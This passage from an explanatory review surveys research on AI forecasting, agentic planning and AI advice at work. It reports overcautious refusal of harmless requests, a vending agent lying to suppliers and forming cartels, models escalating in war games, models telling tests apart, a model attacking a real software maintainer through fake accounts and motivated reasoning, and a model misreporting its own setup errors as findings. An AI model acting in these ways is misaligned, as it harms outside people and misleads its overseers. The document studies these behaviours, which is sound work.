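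Without the account, the newer models often recognized that past decisions had affected the outcomes, then wrote code that ignored this effect. Not all of these responses were careless, because the request did not specify which risk to predict, and many responses included a warning that the code did not estimate what would happen without help. Among the responses that mentioned the problem without fixing it, this warning appeared in 63 of 86 for child welfare, all 21 for employment, and only 25 of 60 for healthcare. The mistake would usually do less damage in healthcare, though, because fewer than 1% of the patients in the data had joined the care program.

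Still, a hotline exists to decide whom to help, and an experienced analyst would either have asked which risk mattered or fixed the code. The models did best on employment, where the data came from a training program and are often used by researchers to teach causal inference. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had learned from the literature on this program. If so, the high score partly reflects familiarity with the case.

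The last row shows that users can avoid most of the problem by writing a few sentences about how past decisions affected the data, but they have to know that these effects matter. Even when Zhang and Coston told the newer models exactly which procedure to use, only 21% of the responses stated any assumption that the procedure depends on.

### How other people will respond

None of the simulated tests above required a model to predict how real people would react. In Lee and colleagues' epidemic, a fixed share of people receive the vaccine, so the model doesn't have to predict how many would refuse it or how many would stop taking precautions afterward.

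*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) comes closer. It tested whether 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier, would reproduce the results of nine laboratory experiments on how people run businesses. Larger models generally did better. The smallest Qwen model failed on six of the nine experiments, while the largest succeeded on seven. Nearly all the models reproduced the results of an experiment on how much stock a single person orders, but even the strongest had difficulty with two others.

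One of the two difficult experiments, by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue (2006), had people play the beer game. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each orders stock from the next, with delays. The other experiment, by Mirko Kremer and Laurens Debo (2016), tested whether customers take a long wait as a sign of quality. If the clinic's patients think that way, shorter waits could put some of them off, which would reverse the response in the first table.

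In both experiments, a person's best choice depends on what others are doing, which may be why the models struggled, but two experiments are too few to be sure. A model can also fail to reproduce people's mistakes because it makes better decisions than they do. It would then predict those people's behavior poorly, and someone planning a change needs accurate predictions.

*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* summarizes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that models could predict the results of economic field experiments but had blind spots around gender, ethnicity and social norms. These blind spots matter for policy because a program that works on average can fail in a community where accepting help carries a stigma.

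Rivals are even harder to predict, since they may change their plans in response to the prediction. The other civilizations in Lee and colleagues' game follow fixed rules, so a model's success there may not carry over to human opponents. Simulated businesses and war games test how well models predict rivals over many turns.

### Judging a request by its wording

A model also has to foresee consequences when it decides whether to answer a request. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "consequence-blindness" for judging a request by how alarming it sounds rather than by what answering it would lead to. One of the paper's examples is a model that refuses to explain how to "kill" a computer process.

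Researchers wrote 600 requests, using both alarming and mild wording for harmful and harmless questions alike. The 12 open models they tested, with up to about 32 billion parameters, refused between 5% and 65% of the harmless requests that sounded alarming. Models that refused fewer of these generally answered more of the harmful requests that sounded mild. The models therefore differed mainly in how cautious they were overall, rather than in how well they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

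Writing out reasoning did not fix this. The ordinary version of one Qwen model refused 38% of the harmless but alarming requests, while the reasoning version refused 57%. Training a small Qwen model on examples of reasoning specifically about consequences reduced both kinds of error, so what a model reasons about may matter more than whether it reasons.

These results don't establish that the models failed to foresee the consequences, because Wu and colleagues scored how the models responded to requests without first asking them to predict the result of answering. A model could correctly predict that killing a computer process would harm nobody and still refuse because safety training made it avoid the word "kill". The test did not include the leading commercial models, which may do much better.

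### The comparison with people

People handle feedback and delay badly too. In a 1989 experiment by John Sterman of MIT using the beer game, customer orders doubled once and then stayed level. The players' own orders rose and fell wildly, largely because players overlooked stock they had ordered but not yet received. Their costs averaged about ten times what a simple ordering rule could have achieved.

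Few studies compare models directly with people, and the ones above mostly favor the models or come out about even. GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments at least as well as human forecasters did, and the best bots forecast real events nearly as well as professionals. For simulated worlds, an earlier *ForecastBench-Sim* paper by Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) includes a pilot in which ten volunteers answered 24 questions about the civilization game. Their combined forecasts scored about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. That is a poor result, but a pilot with ten volunteers doesn't show how well experts would do.

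So the models' mistakes don't mean that a manager should trust intuition instead. The manager can also use a calculation, which keeps track of delays and feedback that are easy to miss when reasoning in one's head or writing a paragraph of advice. That is why a simple rule beat Sterman's players, and textbook equations beat most of the models in the epidemic. A language model can write the calculation. The clinic's manager could ask it for the first table in this section, with an adjustable number of extra patients, and replace the guess of ten a week with the actual count once new patients begin to arrive.

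## How models manage long tasks with lasting consequences

If the clinic's manager handed over the whole job, a language model would have to act on its forecasts as well as make them. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, such as email and a web browser, and showing it the result of each action. An agent might sign a year's lease on extra rooms in January and find in March, after the lease has used up the money, that a second nurse would have been better value. Landlords, staff and patients also respond to what the agent does, so it soon faces a situation it partly created.

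Small errors add up over a long task. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only 37% of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>), while one that is right 99.9% of the time will finish 90% of the time. Real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so their success on long tasks depends on how well they recover as well as how accurate they are.

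### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on running a vending machine business in which each task is easy. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day to operate the machine. It finds suppliers on the web, orders stock by email, sets prices, and instructs a helper program to fill the machine and collect the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates daily sales from prices, weather, the day of the week and the variety of products. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which consists of its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price.

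Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of nine models, averaged $2,218 over five runs. The one person who tried the task made $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run.

The trouble usually started with a small mistake about time. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning. The goods hadn't arrived yet, so it got an error message. A person would probably have checked again later. Sonnet, which had lost $24 of its $500, declared that the business had failed and was closing, and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

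Running out of memory doesn't seem to be the main reason the agents failed, although each could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens and whatever notes it had saved. Backlund and Petersson found that Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and that GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory. The first mistake did almost no damage, and most of the harm came from how the agents reacted to it.

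Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year and averages five runs per model. It also adds complications such as adversarial suppliers, according to the research group Epoch AI. Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of $5,478 at the new version's release in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,017 in February 2026. In a competitive version last summer, three models ran rival machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The competitive and solo scores are not comparable.

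The leading models seem to have overcome the early breakdowns, since they could hardly earn this much if they still often gave up in the first few weeks. But they may still be some way from running the business well. When the new version came out, Andon Labs, Backlund and Petersson's company, estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year.

As models have become better at management, dishonest and anticompetitive behavior has become a problem. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price in the competitive version but soon sold below it.

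The instructions for Vending-Bench 2 tell the agent to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance, and the score counts only money, so the models were arguably doing what Andon Labs asked. But a shop owner who gave the same instruction would probably not want a cartel. A supplier who discovered the lie might also refuse to deal with the shop again, and the score leaves out any losses after the simulated year.

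### A real shop

According to the software firm IntuitionLabs, Anthropic and Andon Labs launched Project Vend in mid-2025, in which Claude ran a small shop in a San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. Anthropic reported that the model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. But the model also passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and asked customers to send money to an account that didn't exist.

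An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense in a shop where nearly every customer was staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would stop giving discounts, but within days it was giving them again. This resembles the bandit task, in which a model worked out the right button and then pressed another.

By December 2025, Anthropic had switched the shop's agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and had opened more shops in New York and London. Weekly losses became rare. The newer models probably explain only part of the improvement, because Anthropic had also given the agent better tools and procedures, including a requirement to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, which acted as chief executive and was supposed to impose discipline, approved generous treatment of customers far more often than it refused.

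The agent remained easy to talk into bad deals. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, journalists persuaded the agent to give its stock away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in the red. Vending-Bench could not have revealed this weakness because it simulates customers with a formula, which can't argue with the agent.

Andon Labs has since put agents called Luna and Mona in charge of physical shops. Mona made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on one event to get exposure, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. Exposure could have been a good reason to take the loss or an excuse for a bad deal, and we can't tell which from the sales figure. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of agents that run vending businesses, makes the broader point that final earnings alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

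### Longer software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that takes people ten hours.

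*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

A model could achieve such a rise mainly by making fewer mistakes, or by catching more of them, without getting any better at looking ahead. Suppose it is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. That chance is 50% per hour if its horizon is one hour, and about 2.5% if its horizon is 27 hours.

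The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the estimates of those times were systematically too high or too low, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

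A model that completes several days' worth of programming has to keep track of its earlier decisions and recover when something breaks, which the first Vending-Bench agents often failed to do. This is planning in the everyday sense, although mistakes in software can often be undone.

The agent can test each change and usually undo one that fails, whereas a clinic can't easily undo a lease. Someone has also defined success in advance, so the agent doesn't have to decide what matters most.

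Some of METR's newer tasks have no clear definition of success. Models are improving on these tasks but are still weaker at them than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them clearly useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR (2026) had noticed a similar split in Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. A model can have a longer time horizon on checkable tasks and still weigh such choices poorly.

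### A new strategy game

Planning gets harder when an opponent is trying to spoil the plan. In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) tested inexpensive models on a strategy game written in November 2026, so no model could have been trained on it. Two players on a small island capture villages, train units and research technologies. A player wins by taking the enemy's capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. Lucca recorded the questions and expected answers before running the games that would answer them.

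The models faced three simple programs. "Random" picks a legal move at random. "Lookahead" tries every legal move and keeps the one that leads to the best position, allowing for the damage the opponent could do next turn. "Rule" follows a short list of priorities, such as capturing a city whenever it can. The table shows how often each player won. The last row shows another program, which simulates five turns ahead.

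| Player | Against random | Against lookahead | Against rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | not played | 0% |
| Ministral 3B | 2% | not played | 0% |
| Gemini decision model | 80% | 22% | 0% |
| Nimble decision model | 100% | 64% | 40% |
| Five-turn search | 100% | 89% | 95% |

The two language models lost most of their games against the random player when they chose from a list of legal moves, although Lucca had expected them to win. One reason may be that they kept ending their turns early. They averaged fewer than one action per turn besides ending the turn, compared with 2.8 for the random player. When the models wrote out their own moves, about 98% were invalid.

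The rule program beat lookahead in 69% of their games, although it never calculates what a move will lead to. Following a consistent plan worked better than looking one step ahead. Nimble did about as well as the rule program, as far as 50 games can show, and the other decision model lost to it every time, so the results are weak evidence about decision models as a class. They provide no evidence about the leading language models, which Lucca could not afford to test.

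### Simulated crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested stronger models in simulated international crises. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, each played all eight countries. All five escalated to some degree, often in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to build up their arms. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old.

In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned at length about what their opponents believed, and sometimes said they would do one thing while preparing to do another. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way, even when it was losing badly.

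GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply when one approached. This may be good strategy, because a player has little reason to care about a war's aftermath if nothing after the last turn affects the result. A real leader would have to live with that aftermath. The models may also have known that they were playing a game, in which launching a missile kills nobody, and people take risks in war games that they would not take in office.

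Payne's results are therefore decent evidence about how models reason when they try to win, and about habits a government should check for before using a model as an adviser. They don't show how likely a model would be to recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

A model that recognizes a simulation may also behave better than usual because it suspects a test. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) examined 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of capability. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds of test apart, often because something in the environment looks fake.

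### Foreseeing harm and being guided by it

In July 2026 a model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without the model's usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

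In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident without internet access. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its record of past work with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

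After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But with all 16 additions, it went ahead with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

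Mythos 5 could evidently foresee the harm when asked, but it may not have considered the harm during the task. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people. In other runs, the model considered the harm and explained it away. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many real programmers have such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported conclusions that would let the model continue.

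Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favored finishing the task, but they did not have enough information about the training to confirm this. Whatever the cause, the model either failed to consider the harm or dismissed it for a false reason, so it did not weigh the harm and decide that the task mattered more.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task as its reason, but the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret,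 because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

Better forecasting would do little for a model that already gives the right answer when asked. A developer could instead make an agent answer a question about harm before any step it can't undo. But the agent's answers may get worse as the task goes on. Mythos 5 became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated the further it got, without evidence to justify the change. It would probably be safer to block the step until a person, or a separate model that isn't trying to finish the task, has answered the question.

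## How AI advice performs and persuades at work

Most organizations still leave the final decision to a person. An employee asks a model for an analysis or a recommendation, then decides what to do. How well this works depends on how good the advice is and how the employee uses it.

### An employee's standard

Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff grade each result against the requirements they would set for a colleague, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*.

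The next month, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) compared six models, including the successors to both leaders. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center.

Many of the weaknesses were in judgment. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup, raised the limit and rerun the experiment.

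These results reflect one employer's idea of good work, and the way Epoch picks its tasks makes the models look a little worse. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test, and now partly automates that step, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. But a score of 82% doesn't mean the model saves 82% of the work, because someone still has to find which requirements it missed.

Missing requirements can be hard to spot when everything in an answer is correct. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work made by Surge AI, which sells training data, describes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that she could exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax on either date. But she qualifies only if she lived there for two of the five years before the sale, so she will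 lose the exclusion around the end of August 2027. The agent left this out. The two dates are therefore less equal than the answer made them seem, because she would have about ten months to find another buyer if one pulled out in October, compared with about seven if it happened in January.

### Finished projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real projects from freelancers in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. Each came with the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours. An AI agent succeeds if human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's.

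The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each reached about 21%.

A better setup explains some of the rise. For the July results, each agent had a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticized the work and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this review especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work, which fits Epoch's observation that models rely on first attempts.

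The index does measure some kinds of choice. A ring designer has to choose the shape of the prongs, for example, and Fable 5 chose a rounded design that the evaluators found unprofessional. But the client has already decided what to commission, and the brief contains all the information the agent needs. Mazeika and colleagues also excluded projects that require contact with other people. The agent never has to ask the client which of two aims matters more, or say that the project is a bad idea.

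They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. An agent can therefore succeed with an advertisement that looks professional but brings in no customers. A score of 41.3% is strong evidence that models can carry out many commissions well, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have advised the client on what to commission.

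### Doctors, clinics and small businesses

Trials in which people make decisions with a model's help come closer to measuring the value of its advice. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 practicing physicians five simulated cases based on real patients. The cases covered not only diagnosis but also what to do next, which often involves tradeoffs. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual sources.

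Physicians who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) on rubrics written by experts than those who didn't. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the improvement may have come from extra thought. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the physicians who used it.

In the same group's earlier diagnosis trial of 50 physicians, published in 2024, access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to the physicians' scores. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, so those with access had good advice available but didn't make much use of it.

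The gap was even larger when Bean and colleagues (2025) asked 1,298 members of the British public to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. Three models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full description. People who talked to the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Those using the models often left out details the model needed, or didn't pick up the right suggestion from its answer.

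*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a newer trial covering 39,849 visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the study. Some clinicians had an AI tool that checked their notes and decisions during the visit and interrupted them only if it found a likely problem. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The study found no significant difference in how patients said they felt afterward, so we know more about the tool's effect on decisions than on health.

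Business advice has had more mixed results. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave randomly selected small-business owners in Kenya access to a GPT-4-based assistant through WhatsApp. The researchers could not detect an average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial did about 15% better with the assistant, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

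According to the later version of the paper, the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. A struggling shop that follows general advice to cut prices or advertise more may lose money it can't spare. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer assistant might ask about the shop's finances first, but the owner would still decide which suggestions to follow.

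Experience also seems to help people who work with agents. In a study of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent, Anthropic found that those who know the subject of the work succeed more often and recover more easily from errors. Knowing the subject mattered more than programming skill. The study was observational, so the experts may have brought tasks that were easier to specify.

Expertise doesn't always protect people from bad advice. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a program that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. They were presumably the most likely to be harmed, since a program less perceptive than its user can help only by catching lapses.

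### A coin flip behind the recommendation

When someone follows good advice, it is hard to tell whether its quality or the way it was written persuaded them. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an October 2026 Anthropic study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, avoided this problem by choosing the agent's position at random.

They asked 50 professional analysts to work with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. Some members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board would extend it to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, and otherwise stop it. The analysts had to make four decisions on the way to a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options in each:

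| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms | Levels of productivity, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | All members |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |

All of these options were defensible, and the board had not said what it meant by productivity. The analysts didn't know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each decision and for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it.

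The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions. An analyst who ignored the agent would still have agreed with it about half the time by chance, so the agent didn't necessarily settle 86% of the decisions. The coin changed the probability of choosing a particular option by 72 percentage points. If nobody deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, the agent settled 72% of the decisions, and the analysts happened to agree with it on half of the other 28%.

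Having an opinion beforehand gave analysts limited protection from the agent's influence. Those who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), research experience, education and distrust of AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence either.

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a much weaker effect, shifting it by 17 points with a margin of error that includes zero (p = 0.069). But the earlier decisions had already strongly influenced the recommendation. Suppose the service raised yield per hectare by 5% and yield per unit of cost by 2%. An analyst whom the agent had persuaded to use the first measure would recommend extending the service, while one persuaded to use the second would recommend stopping it, even if the agent never mentioned the recommendation.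 In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier positions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or stop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Afterward, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions correctly but gave an incomplete account of why they had made them. The Transmitter describes the same thing in estate agents who valued houses after seeing an asking price that researchers had altered. The price swayed them as much as it swayed students, but unlike the students, who admitted this, the estate agents largely denied it.

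The analysts have a reasonable defense. Anyone asked why they measured yield per hectare would naturally give the argument for it, whoever thought of it first. The agent's arguments were honest, and accepting one of two defensible options is not a mistake. Some analysts may also have gone along with the agent because they had no preference, and might have resisted more if a real cooperative's money had depended on the choice.

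Still, most of the same analysts would have defended the opposite choice if the coin had landed the other way. A board that read the report would see a well-argued case for one measure, with no way to know that a different coin flip would have produced an equally good case for the other. In ordinary use, the model's default preference takes the place of the coin. If many teams use the same model, they may all reach the same conclusion and mistake it for independent agreement. Trendslop, the fashionable strategic advice that models give to very different companies, could spread this way through consultants who believe it is their own.

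The agent also seems to have improved the work. Reviewers found serious flaws in the method or code of 6% of the analyses done with it, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes rather than 90. The comparison was not randomized. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that the group without the agent consisted of 11 analysts who had chosen not to use it, so 55% is six people. The difference is large enough that the agent probably prevented some errors, but the group is too small to estimate how many.

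The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This would be a serious concern for a borderline result such as the effect on the recommendation, but it matters much less for an effect of 72 points.

### Confidence and hesitation

Fluent advice can make it harder to admit that one doesn't know, which is sometimes the best response to a question. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders reported an experiment on this in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. More than 300 managers and executives predicted Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed the question with colleagues and others consulted ChatGPT, after which everyone could revise their forecast.

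The executives who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2. The ChatGPT group also became more overconfident, and its forecasts were worse. Luck may have affected which group was more accurate, because all the forecasts were about one company's shares, but it is less likely to explain the difference in confidence. A colleague may frown or say that the price has already risen too far, whereas ChatGPT gave a detailed and confident analysis.

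In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each was to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy. They trusted answers with longer explanations more, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, as measured by its internal probabilities, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

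People can also make better decisions when a model expresses uncertainty. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions using an AI search tool. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, mainly because they accepted fewer of its mistakes. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect. Models could therefore help people by hedging when they are likely to be wrong, but they rarely decline to answer even when a wrong answer carries a heavy penalty.

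People's ratings of advice are a poor guide to whether it was sound. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. For each choice, the researchers designed one option to be best and three to be worse. One adviser was neutral. The other two had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and one of these also used established influence techniques.

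The two misaligned advisers raised the odds that someone would prefer the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. In financial choices, 87% and 79% of people called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. In emotional choices, 86.5% called one of the misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 87.2% for the neutral one, so a company that asked its staff whether such an adviser was helpful would not detect the problem.

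### Sound advice and persuasive advice

In a 2023 trial reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked consultants at Boston Consulting Group which of a company's brands its chief executive should invest in. A spreadsheet seemed to point to one brand, but notes from staff interviews showed that another was the right choice. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI chose correctly, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used GPT-4. Graders still rated the GPT-4 users' written recommendations higher, even when those users had picked the wrong brand.

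A current model would probably read the interviews correctly. But if the company had judged the consultants' work by the writing alone, it would have concluded that GPT-4 helped. Testing whether advice is sound requires checking the choice against the facts and the client's aims, which the analyst trial roughly attempted by counting serious flaws. The trial did very well at measuring how persuasive advice is, which requires varying the advice and seeing how much decisions change with it.

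The two can also call for different remedies. Advice improved decisions most clearly in the Nairobi clinics, where clinicians decided first and the tool then pointed to a particular problem they could check. It also helped the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial on patient care, and the Kenyan owners who could already tell which suggestions suited their shops. A better model would further improve such advice.

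It would not solve the problem in the analyst trial, where both options were sound. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent should present the strongest case for each side, or ask for the user's view before giving its own. Asking first may not be enough, since many analysts dropped a view they already held. Turner would have the agent state each choice, explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, and work out how the conclusion changes under the alternatives. For the cooperative, that would mean giving the board estimates both per hectare and per unit of cost, and letting it say which kind of productivity it meant.

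## How to test decision quality

People judging a decision find it hard to ignore good writing or a good result, though neither shows that the decision was sound. Good writing swayed the graders in the Boston Consulting Group trial, and Baron and Hershey found a similar effect for results. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and reminded them to judge the thinking behind each one. The students gave a physician's decision to go ahead with a bypass operation an average rating of 0.85 when the patient recovered and −0.05 when he died.

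Each student saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed 692 people one version each. The decision's outcome shifted their ratings by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. It also shifted the ratings of people who said that outcomes should not count.

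A bad result can be legitimate evidence of a bad decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew. If a patient dies and the records are missing, an evaluator can reasonably suspect that the physician overlooked something. This applies less to a language model, because the prompt shows exactly what the user told it.

### What goes into a decision

A sound decision needs good options, information and objectives, and a model may be better at supplying some of these than others. *Assessing the Quality of Large Language Models and Human Inputs to a Decision* (Abbas, Hupman and Monger, 2026) proposes a framework for assessing what models and people each contribute, with two benchmark case studies.

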